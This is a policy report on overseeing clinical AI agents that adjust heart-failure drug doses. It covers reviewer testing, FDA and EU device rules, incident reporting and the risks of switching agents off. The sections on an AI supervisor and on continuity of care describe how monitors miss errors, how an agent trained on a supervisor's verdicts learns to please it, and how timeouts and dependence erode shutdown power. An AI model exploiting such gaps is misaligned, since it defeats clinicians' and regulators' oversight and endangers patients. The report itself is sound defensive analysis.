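A clinic can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding wrong orders to the queue, as the trials did, while separate software keeps those orders from reaching a pharmacy. Airport security tests its screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. Utah's figures for how often physicians agreed with Doctronic's agent can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knew which renewals were wrong. Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 orders would also raise the share of wrong orders from 2% to nearly 7%, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. The test's value depends on which errors are planted, so the clinic should include orders that contradict a letter deep in the chart as well as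 easily spotted errors such as a tenfold overdose.

If two people each spend 30 seconds on an order and each independently catch 60% of errors, only 3.2 wrong orders in 1,000 get through, and the reviews take less than 17 hours in total. But if either person can block an order, the number wrongly rejected nearly doubles, from 49 with one reviewer to about 96. Independence is also hard to achieve, because the second reviewer must not see the first one's decision and should work from different information. The Spanish doctors' overlap with an assistant they couldn't see suggests that even separate reviewers will share some mistakes.

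Workload limits protect the review time that every other remedy depends on. A clinic with 200 dose changes a week needs 10 hours of review at three minutes each. If it schedules only two hours, each order gets 36 seconds, regardless of what the safety case specifies. The clinic could instead limit the agent to the 40 orders that clinicians can review in two hours, and have them treat the remaining patients as they did before. But it would then lose much of the labour saving it bought the agent for, so managers will have a strong reason to raise the limit. To do so, they should have to plant errors in the orders and show that reviewers still catch as many at the faster pace.

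## Approval, model changes and incident reporting

In the United States, outside review of an agent before patients use it depends largely on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. The manufacturer of a device that changes drug doses normally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it, and must report serious injuries afterwards. Manufacturers of software that isn't a device have neither duty, so the clinic's own checks may be the only ones.

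### When an agent is a medical device

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The law firm Frier Levitt points out that software must meet all four of the law's criteria to qualify:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
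- It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
- The manufacturer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA reinterpreted these criteria in guidance issued on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did this without seeking public comment, and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. In 2022 the FDA held that software recommending a single option, rather than a list, failed the third criterion. In a change that matters for dosing, it now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

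The criteria give different answers for the diuretic agent at different levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Recommends 80 mg to the cardiologist and shows the weights, test results and guideline behind the advice | Probably not a device |
| A2 | Prepares the order and a message to the patient, then waits for approval | Unclear, because it does more than advise |
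| A3 | Changes the dose within preset limits | A device, because no professional reviews a recommendation first |

Even for A1, device status is uncertain. Weights that a nurse typed into the chart are ordinary medical information, but a stream of readings from a connected scale might count as a "pattern", which CITI Program, a research-training organisation, lists among the features that make software more likely to be a device. An agent that asks the patient about her symptoms and tells her how many tablets to take is also hard to describe as advising a professional. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still cover software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

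The fourth criterion is weaker than it looks because it depends on what the manufacturer intends, not on what the cardiologist does. The software's legal status stays the same even if he approves forty recommendations without opening any of the supporting information, or if that information is wrong, as with the outdated medication list.

At A3 the agent begins to resemble an insulin pump. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop controllers, the FDA asks manufacturers to analyse how patients' bodies vary, what happens when a sensor fails, and how the device moves to a fallback mode. The guidance also covers users who trust the automation too much or lose the skill to take over. The diuretic agent doesn't fit the definition of a closed-loop controller neatly, since the patient takes the tablets herself and no sensor measures her potassium, but its manufacturer would need to answer the same questions.

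### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, no device then on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The diuretic agent's manufacturer would therefore have few precedents to follow.

The paper proposes two scales for judging risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps on the first: software that informs, directs an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. These roughly match A0 to A3. The second scale is the harm a wrong output could cause. A diuretic agent at A3 would rank high on both. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) adds that patient-facing software may need stronger controls, because patients are less able to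 recognise an error.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on medical training. The manufacturer would first run the product on standard tests, then confirm its performance using real patients' data, shadow mode, actors playing patients, or a prospective study. Lenz thinks the methods are reasonable but sees them as familiar verification and validation under new names. She adds that a manufacturer has to derive its pass marks from a specification of what the product should do, but the FDA doesn't explain how to write one for software whose answers vary.

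The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. For an agent that can injure people, the trade makes sense only if the monitoring would detect those injuries quickly.

None of this is policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that key guidance on AI came years after the agency's 2019 discussion paper, and that individual approvals set the policy in the meantime. The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents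 and says only that some will be devices and others won't. The ADVOCATE teams may therefore help to write the rules they apply under. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, said in ARPA-H's announcement of the teams that the programme would matter for work on continuous monitoring of autonomous clinical AI.

### Who may prescribe

The FDA controls which devices a company may sell, while the states decide who may practise medicine. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it, and the states issue those licences. So the FDA could authorise the diuretic agent as a device without giving it the right to sign a prescription. At A3 the clinic would probably have to treat each dose change as made under the cardiologist's authority. Through its waivers, Utah can promise not to enforce its own licensing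 rules, but it can't declare that the software meets federal device law.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a prescribing practitioner if the FDA has authorised the software and the state allows it to prescribe. The House sent the bill to committee in January 2025, and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Doctors' organisations want the law to stop AI from taking the place of physicians. In March 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) received a resolution asking it to draft model legislation under which AI could not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care (American Medical Association, 2026). The resolution also sought to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies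 Assert* describes how a similar request from Texas led the AMA to adopt a policy of seeking legislation and regulation. The AMA also opposes licensing AI as a physician (American Medical Association, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). States do not have to follow these professional bodies' positions.

### Earned authority or faster access

The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework is more open to agents than those resolutions. Kallur summarises it as four sets of questions for anyone who adopts a clinical agent. The diuretic clinic might answer them like this:

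| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | Adjusts furosemide for adults with stable heart failure at one clinic |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Shadow-mode results and a trial; failure can cause dehydration or a dangerous heart rhythm |
| What may it do, and under what conditions? | One change a week between 20 and 80 mg, after a normal potassium result |
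| Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? | The cardiologist for the limits, the product company for the software, the clinic for staffing |

Clinics should revisit the second and third answers regularly, since new evidence can justify giving the agent more or less authority. The evidence should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm. The order of the questions is sound because it makes the clinic define the task before it debates autonomy. But the questions have no pass marks, so completing the form does not show that a clinic has been cautious.

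The case for faster approval rests on the harm patients suffer without an agent. ARPA-H says more than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, argues that the barrier is often access to a clinician, not a lack of effective drugs. If he is right, each year spent on approval also leads to deaths that incident reports don't record.

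The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, adopted much of this argument in a non-binding roadmap on 13 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, CMS favours a "better than today" standard and would start with low-risk uses. It wants one national standard to replace differing state rules, and an FDA route to market that might override state requirements. These changes could weaken the role that Utah and other states are now testing. In December, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* that the administration was also preparing to have insurance cover clinical AI.

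CMS cites a study in which a Microsoft system solved 85.5% of difficult diagnostic cases and practising physicians solved about 20%. This is little evidence about the diuretic agent, whose patient already has a diagnosis and needs someone to notice the ibuprofen. The access argument is stronger for a county with no cardiologist than for a clinic that has one. It supports running trials in such counties first, but it doesn't show that an untested agent would be better than what those patients have today.

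### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law doesn't have the American exemption for advice that a professional can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine software in all three classes. The diuretic agent would therefore need outside assessment even at A1, where a company could probably sell it in the US without such an assessment.

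The EU's AI Act adds duties for devices that need this assessment. Manufacturers must manage risks, document their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. A system that controls treatment therefore needs a fallback as well as a stop button.

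EU legislators have postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most of the requirements for medical devices to device law. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are already in force, and they require developers to give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and can't do.

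In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Great Britain's rules put much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves. The MHRA plans to move more of it into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, and asked it to make recommendations in 2026. Until new rules take effect, the clinical safety cases that England requires under DCB0129 and DCB0160 may be harder for a low-class product to satisfy than device law.

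### Changes after approval

Approval covers the product the regulator examined. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA built its frameworks for static devices with specific uses. A manufacturer that significantly changes its software normally has to apply again, which would be unworkable for a product that improves every month.

The FDA uses predetermined change control plans to approve expected changes in advance. Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* explains that the manufacturer files the plan with its first application. The plan's three parts describe each change, set out how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The manufacturer can release a change without a new application if it passes the tests, and otherwise keeps the old version in use.

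| Change to the diuretic agent | Could a plan cover it? | Invented test, or the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Train the letter reader on letters from a second hospital | Yes | It finds the true dose in 99.5% of new charts and does no worse at the first hospital |
| Reword the question about painkillers | Yes | Simulated patients mention ibuprofen at least as often as before |
| Add spironolactone | No | A new drug with a different danger, since it raises potassium |
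| Include patients on dialysis | No | A new group of patients |
| Move to the model developer's next general model | Doubtful | The company can't say in advance what will change |

The last row is the most difficult because a new general model can change how the agent reads letters, phrases questions, chooses tools and decides to escalate, all in one update. The product company can't always refuse the update, because developers retire old versions. A plan could still cover the switch if its tests examined everything the agent does, but that would amount to revalidating the whole product.

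An unannounced change is worse, since nobody knows there is anything to test. The company could check for changes by running the agent on 200 fresh charts and raising an alarm if it gets the current dose wrong in four or more. Suppose the approved version is wrong in 0.5% of charts. If an update raises this to 3%, the check has an 85% chance of raising the alarm. If the update raises it to 1%, which doubles the number of patients with a wrong dose, the chance is only 14%. A contract that specifies the model version and requires notice before any change would protect patients better than trying to detect changes from a small sample.

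The FDA says the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even if another company built the model inside it. According to Covington, the agency asked for ideas on detecting and responding to model developers' updates, including contracts and technical controls. It also proposed voluntary "master files". A developer would give information about its model directly to the FDA, and product companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would help developers that want to keep their methods secret from customers. But a developer that sees little profit in medicine would not have to file anything, and even a good file would describe the general model, not how it reads cardiology letters.

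A product can also get worse when nobody changes it. For example, if the hospital adopts a new letter template, the agent may stop finding the dose. Lenz explains that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, so this kind of decline may not trigger it. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that a draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cassidy, took comments until 1 December 2026. Rolling review could shorten the wait for a planned update, but the manufacturer still has to know about a change before submitting it for review.

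### From injury to correction

Suppose the model developer updates its model on a Thursday night, and the update causes the AI agent that sets diuretic doses to stop asking about vomiting. On Friday the agent raises the dose for a patient who has had a stomach infection for two days. On Monday she faints, and an emergency doctor finds that her potassium is dangerously low. He correctly records "low potassium due to furosemide" and treats her. Low potassium is a known side effect of the drug, so he has no reason to ask how the dose was chosen.

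The first record of the injury therefore doesn't mention the agent. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) explain in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper, that patients and families often notice harm first, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. Staff may also not know that a workflow contains AI, and frequent updates change the risks without their noticing. The diuretic patient does receive messages from the agent, so her daughter might connect the fainting with Friday's message if someone asks her.

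A hospital in the United States has ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. It must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then generally has 30 days to report to the FDA. It must also report a malfunction that injured nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Doctors' offices are exempt from mandatory reporting, so if the patient's heart clinic is a private practice, its report is voluntary, and the hospital that treats her may not know that a device was involved. These rules don't apply if the software isn't legally a device.

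Reports that reach the FDA often contain too little information to show whether the AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning. They judged that the AI might have contributed in 108 of them (25%) and that another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to decide. The true share could be anything up to about 60%. The study covered only reports about products that the FDA already listed as AI devices, so it would miss an injury that a doctor recorded as a drug side effect.

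Duke Health has tried to fix the first part of this problem by adding an AI flag to its safety reporting system. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the severity, cause and remedy of each event, including near misses, and managers can follow trends on a dashboard. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with a named person accountable for each.

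The flag is easy to add and uses a system that staff already know. But Joyce and colleagues give no figures on how many more incidents it finds, and it depends on a person suspecting the AI, so the emergency doctor in the example wouldn't tick it. For an agent that writes orders, having software label each one could work better. The clinic could then search automatically for patients who had a dangerous potassium result or a hospital admission within two weeks of a dose change. The search would return many patients whom the agent hadn't harmed, but it wouldn't depend on anyone suspecting the AI.

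To find the cause, investigators need the exact model version, the chart entries the agent read, its questions and the patient's answers. If the developer has already replaced the model, the product company may be unable to reproduce Friday's decision and will have to rely on its logs. A single case won't show that the update was responsible, so someone has to compare conversations from before and after Thursday night and notice that the agent stopped asking about vomiting. The company can then add a fixed rule that blocks any dose increase until the patient has answered that question, test the rule, and warn other clinics. Patients whose doses the agent raised after the update also need a call, since some may have low potassium and no symptoms yet.

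### An AI that supervises the agent

ADVOCATE's planners want Stanford University's supervisory system to catch such errors before the patient takes the drug. ARPA-H describes three stages, each using more computing power than the one before: a filter for outliers, a check against rules, and an auditing agent that researches the case in depth. The auditing agent gives a reason for each claim it checks so a person can inspect its work. The system is meant to work for any disease, so it could supervise the diuretic agent too.

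Running the stages in this order saves money, because a deep audit of every message would be expensive, but it could miss the most familiar error in the diuretic example. Raising furosemide from 40 to 80 mg after a 2 kg weight gain is an ordinary decision, so it isn't an outlier. The dose is within the limits and the potassium result is normal, so it breaks no rule. Only the auditing agent would be likely to open the cardiologist's letter and find that the patient already takes 80 mg, and it never receives this case if it audits only those that the earlier stages flag. As with an agent's own escalations, auditing a random sample of unflagged cases would show how often this happens.

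The ibuprofen is harder to catch because no document mentions it. Even if the supervisor reads the whole chart, it will find no contradiction and may write a convincing justification for the wrong dose. Like any check that lacks the same information as the agent, it could catch 90% of the errors that the chart reveals and still miss most errors overall. A test built only from errors that the chart reveals would give it a score of 90%.

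The clinical agent and its supervisor may also make the same mistakes if they run on the same general model, or on models trained on much the same text. Both might misread the same abbreviation in a letter, for example. Using another developer's model reduces this risk but may not remove it. A product company could also train its agent on the supervisor's verdicts, and the agent would then learn to produce what the supervisor approves, even where the supervisor is wrong. ADVOCATE's teams will develop their safety benchmarks and evaluation protocols together, which makes the systems easier to connect but may also build the same assumptions into them. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme separately. It could plant errors that neither team has seen, including some that only a phone call to the patient would reveal.

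Someone also needs to be available to respond to the supervisor. If it blocks a dose increase at 2 a.m. when no clinician is on duty, it may prevent an overdose or leave a breathless patient without the treatment she needs.

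## Continuity of care and its effect on oversight

Switching off an AI agent that manages diuretics can interrupt care for all its patients at once. The agent may be making dangerous mistakes, but patients also depend on it for dose changes, blood tests and a reply when they feel worse. The harm from stopping it depends on the drug, how much warning the clinic has, and whether anyone is ready to take over.

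### When "off" is dangerous

A patient whose AI agent stops running still has medicine at home. She comes to harm if the medicine runs out, or if her dose stays the same when it should change.

| Treatment | Effect of an abrupt gap | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin in type 1 diabetes | Glucose climbs and the blood turns acidic | Hours to a day or two |
| Beta-blockers, which slow the heart | The heart speeds up, which can cause chest pain or a heart attack in people with narrowed arteries | Days to about two weeks |
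| Paroxetine and venlafaxine, two antidepressants | Dizziness, nausea, anxiety and sensations like electric shocks | A day to several days |
| Furosemide in heart failure | Fluid returns to the legs and lungs | Days |

US labels for several beta-blockers carry a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent type, against stopping suddenly, and doctors normally lower the dose over a week or two. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows the company's agent to renew several beta-blockers and both of these antidepressants, but not insulin.

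Stopping a renewal agent leaves some time to react. If 5,000 patients have 90-day supplies that run out at an even rate, about 111 patients run out in the first 48 hours. With 30-day supplies, about 333 do.

Stopping an agent that adjusts doses can cause trouble sooner. Suppose it tells a patient on Friday to take 80 mg of furosemide and is due to tell her on Monday to go back to 40 mg. If the clinic switches the agent off on Saturday, she never gets the second message, keeps taking 80 mg and becomes dehydrated. The clinic could not safely tell every patient to continue their current dose, because she needs to reduce hers.

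### Stopping the agent for 5,000 patients

In this invented example, the agent manages 5,000 patients and changes 200 doses a week. At 8 a.m. on a Saturday, the clinic finds an order in the wrong patient's chart and suspends the agent, as its safety case requires.

No single record reliably lists every current dose. The medication list may be out of date, and the pharmacy doesn't know which patients the agent told to take two of the tablets they had at home. The agent's log should be complete, but the clinic has just stopped trusting the agent, and the log may be unavailable if the company's servers are down. The patient usually knows what she took this morning, but not that the agent planned to lower her dose on Monday.

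Once the agent is no longer running, someone else has to read the results of pending blood tests. If the laboratory sends results to the agent, they go unread until someone redirects them, even a low potassium result that needs action the same day. The clinic also has to work out which tests the agent was about to order.

| Work in the first 48 hours (invented figures) | Patients | Minutes each | Clinician hours |
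|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm doses that the agent changed in the past week | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Read incoming test results and act on them | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Assess patients with new symptoms or rapid weight gain | 200 | 20 | 67 |
| Take over cases the agent had already escalated | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Answer calls from worried patients | 500 | 6 | 50 |
| Total | | | 210 |

The clinic needs 18 clinicians if each can do 12 hours of this work in two days and the clinic has a reliable list of doses. Without that list, someone also has to confirm the doses of the other 4,800 patients. At ten minutes each, that adds 800 hours and brings the total to 85 clinicians. Most of those calls could wait, since a stable patient can usually take the same tablets on Sunday as on Saturday. But without the list, the clinic can't tell which patients are on a temporary dose and need a call first.

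A clinic that had one nurse for every 250 patients before it bought the agent would have employed 20 nurses, enough to cover those two days. If it has since cut the team to five, it is 13 nurses short.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computer systems until it pays. An attack can cut off a hospital's access to its records, scanners and drug-dispensing systems without warning, so researchers can study these attacks to measure the harm from a sudden interruption.

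In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. The first group would be sicker even without an attack, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To correct for this, they made the same comparison at matched hospitals elsewhere in the same state and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

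The in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1), against an average of 3.74%. That is a relative increase of 34%, or one extra death for about every 79 patients present. When Neprash and colleagues instead used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the rise was 1.40 points, a relative increase of 38%.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's main comparison group was all eligible hospitals in the same state, and they found a rise of only 0.77 points (*P* = 0.07). They also found no similar increase when they counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Attacks may therefore have delayed some discharges, so that people who would have died soon after leaving died in hospital instead. But the increase was larger, at 36–55%, in the 31 attacks where news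 reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as we would expect if the disruption itself killed patients.

The earlier version also helps to explain how attacks might cause harm. Patient volume fell by 17–25% in the first week and Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, but clinical staffing didn't change compared with other hospitals. Staff were working without the records and equipment they normally used. A fallback that only adds nurses would leave them without those records and equipment too.

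A cyberattack can also disrupt care at nearby hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of neighbouring hospitals in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5%. The lower rate could be one patient in 22, so chance may explain part of the fall. Neprash and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals, but that group excludes anyone whose ambulance had to drive further.

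These death rates do not apply directly to the diuretic agent. Its patients are at home and mostly stable, and a clinic that suspends it keeps its other records and its telephones. The comparison is closer if the product company holds the only current list of doses, because a clinic that loses access to the agent then also loses part of the record.

### The CrowdStrike outage and ordinary downtime

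A bad update from a model developer would be more like the faulty one that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024, which crashed computers in many industries. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers failed and staff moved to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

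*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) measured the effect on hospitals by scanning their internet addresses before, during and after the outage. It detected disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, nearly one in five of the outages affected systems that staff use directly in patient care. But 58.5% of the services were either non-clinical or impossible to classify. A scan can show that a service stopped responding, but not why it stopped or whether a patient was harmed. CrowdStrike disputed the study.

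Shorter failures of record systems seem to do less harm. Harrison, Siwani and colleagues matched 4,103 surgical patients who went through an outage of more than an hour with the same number who didn't. Those exposed to an outage spent longer in the operating room and in hospital, but were not significantly more likely to die within 30 days, according to AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety. Outages are easier to cope with in surgery, though, because the people treating the patient are in the room and know what she has received.

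When a critical care system at King's College Hospital in London failed without warning, staff transferred all prescribing to paper. In a conference abstract, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked charts during the changeover, but not consistently.

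Voluntary incident reports give a much lower count. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2017), only 76 of 80,381 safety reports explicitly described an event linked to downtime. Nearly half of the 76 involved laboratory orders and results. In 46% of the 76, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital didn't have one (*5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*, Becker's Hospital Review). That percentage probably overstates how often procedures fail, because staff have nothing to report when a downtime goes smoothly.

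### Does the need for continuity weaken oversight?

Suppose a fault in the agent injures *w* patients a week, the company needs *T* weeks to fix it, and stopping the agent in the meantime would injure *s* patients. Stopping it reduces the total number of injuries only if:

*w* × *T* > *s*

If a faulty agent injures 10 patients a week and takes three weeks to repair, leaving it on during the repair will injure 30 patients. If the clinic has no fallback and stopping the agent would injure 1% of its 5,000 patients, or 50, even a regulator who cares only about patients should leave it running. If a fallback would reduce the injuries from stopping to 0.1%, or five patients, the regulator should stop the agent immediately.

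The worse the fallback care, the more harm an agent can do before stopping it makes sense. A regulator may therefore have good reason to hesitate, and hesitation does not necessarily mean it is timid or too close to the industry. Poor fallback care also gives the agent's manufacturer bargaining power, and the manufacturer partly controls how good that care is.

A regulator faced this choice with a physical device after Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea machines in June 2021. The foam that muffled their noise could break down, and patients could inhale the particles or gases. Patients on life-sustaining ventilators were told not to stop or change their treatment before speaking to their doctor, because losing the ventilator could kill them much sooner than the foam could. Repairs and replacements took a long time, and the new foam in some repaired ventilators also caused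 problems. A 2024 court settlement barred Philips from selling new machines of these types in the United States until it met certain conditions, but let it keep servicing the ones patients already had.

The need for continuity kept some patients on machines with a known fault, but it didn't prevent the recall or the later limit on sales. The advice to patients doesn't show whether this need also delayed the announcement of the recall.

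Emergency overrides weaken control more gradually. Many hospitals let staff bypass the access limits on a patient's record because a refusal could be dangerous in an emergency. Røstad and Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital in 2006 and found that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception. The logs were also too large, and the reasons staff gave too uninformative, for anyone to check them for misuse.

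Infusion pumps with built-in dose limits have had a similar problem. In a controlled trial that Rothschild and colleagues published in 2005, the limits did not significantly reduce serious medication errors, and nurses bypassed the pumps' drug library about a quarter of the time. Nurses may have had good reasons for some of the bypasses, and later pump designs make bypassing harder.

The same thing would probably happen with clinical agents, although this is an inference. Suppose a clinic requires approval for every dose change but, so that patients don't wait all weekend, lets a change go ahead if nobody responds within four hours. Clinicians work 40 hours a week, and the agent proposes 200 changes a week, spread evenly over all 168 hours. Even if clinicians promptly review everything they can, about 129 changes, or 64%, take effect without approval. The clinic would still describe its agent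 as A2, although most changes happened at A3.

Supporters of automation see continuity as a reason to use agents. Doctronic argued in its proposal to Utah that automated refills would improve continuity and so help patients keep taking their medicine. An agent doesn't go on leave, and it can answer on a Friday night in a county with no cardiologist. Human care has gaps every week, but few of them appear in studies of outages.

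The opposing worry is that an agent replaces many small gaps in care with one large one. Suppose that under human management 1% of the 5,000 patients have a gap in care in any week, or 2,600 patient-weeks a year. An agent cuts this to 0.2%, or 520 patient-weeks, but also stops for one week a year. With no fallback, the shutdown adds 5,000 patient-weeks, and the total of 5,520 is worse than under human management. If a fallback covers 90% of patients during that week, the total is 1,020, which is much better. So the argument for automation is strong only where the clinic has also paid for a fallback.

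Lawmakers may not require a plan for breakdowns. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, a paper on a failure that lasted several days in a Swedish county of 457,000 people, notes that the law sets strict terms for access to records but is less detailed about who must keep record systems working or plan for a breakdown.

### When a supplier withdraws the model

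The model developer can also stop the agent, even if the agent has made no errors. Developers routinely retire old models, and they may suspend a current one over a danger unrelated to heart failure, such as its ability to help with cyberattacks.

Developers give notice before routinely retiring a model. If the notice is 60 days, the clinic can run the replacement in shadow mode on about 1,700 dose decisions. Even if it finds no harmful errors, the 95% upper bound on the harmful error rate is about 0.17%, well above the limit of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) in the invented safety case. The clinic then has to accept weaker evidence, return dose changes to a clinician, or ask the developer to keep the old model running.

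A suspension may leave no time for testing. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 involved a recent model, so a product company can't protect itself just by keeping up with new releases. OpenAI's pauses that year mainly concerned training and internal work on its most capable models. These pauses need not interrupt a product that runs on a model already on sale.

Neither event alone is evidence that patients were harmed. Establishing harm would require knowing which clinical products used the affected model, what replaced it, and whether any doses were late or wrong. A patient's chart is unlikely to contain any of this information.

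Having clinical customers could also make a developer slower to suspend an unsafe model. If thousands of patients depend on the model, the developer might exempt medical products from the suspension, just as Philips patients kept using their ventilators after the recall. An exemption of a few weeks would be reasonable if the danger did not affect clinical use, but much harder to defend if the model had begun to misread charts.

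### How Utah's pilot could end

Utah kept broad power to stop Doctronic. Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company loses its protection when it receives notice. If a change in the law makes part of the agreement unenforceable and the parties can't agree on a new one, the agreement ends as of the day the law took effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a company has no property right in taking part, so Doctronic couldn't easily claim that the state had taken its property.

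Patients get much less protection. The agreement does not require anyone to tell them that the service has ended, provide a bridging supply of medicine or hand their care over to another prescriber. Doctronic must give the state a written report within 30 days of the end date, but the state exempted Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available. A new doctor might have to work out a patient's past treatment from pharmacy data. Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but that physician may never have spoken to the patient.

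Most patients would probably manage if the AI stopped renewing prescriptions. Many would have weeks of tablets left, and each has had a human prescriber at some point. Doctronic told the state that it had more than 100 physicians in Utah, who could take over renewals if the company chose to pay for this. The patients most at risk are those with no primary care provider, whom the state particularly hoped the pilot would help.

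The office promises patients in any active pilot free access to a physician at any hour, but this promise does not cover patients whose pilot has ended. In pilots that start new treatments, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. This lets patients continue treatment after the agent loses its authority. So far the rule covers acne creams and pelvic-floor exercises, which are among the safest treatments to interrupt.

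Utah could add a short handover clause to its agreements. The company would send each patient's drug, dose and run-out date to a named clinic, and its physicians would handle renewals due in the next 30 days. For 5,000 patients with 90-day supplies, that means about 1,667 renewals, or 278 hours at ten minutes each. The state could require the company to set aside money for this work before the pilot begins, since a company that closes for lack of money can't pay for it afterwards.

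The pilot does not yet show that patients' dependence on a service makes regulators hesitate to suspend it. When Utah refused to suspend the pilot in April 2026, the service was only about three months old, and officials cited the earlier professional review and the physician who approved every renewal. A decision on whether to suspend the service after it had run for several years and served many thousands of patients would be a harder test.

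### Designs that keep the power to stop

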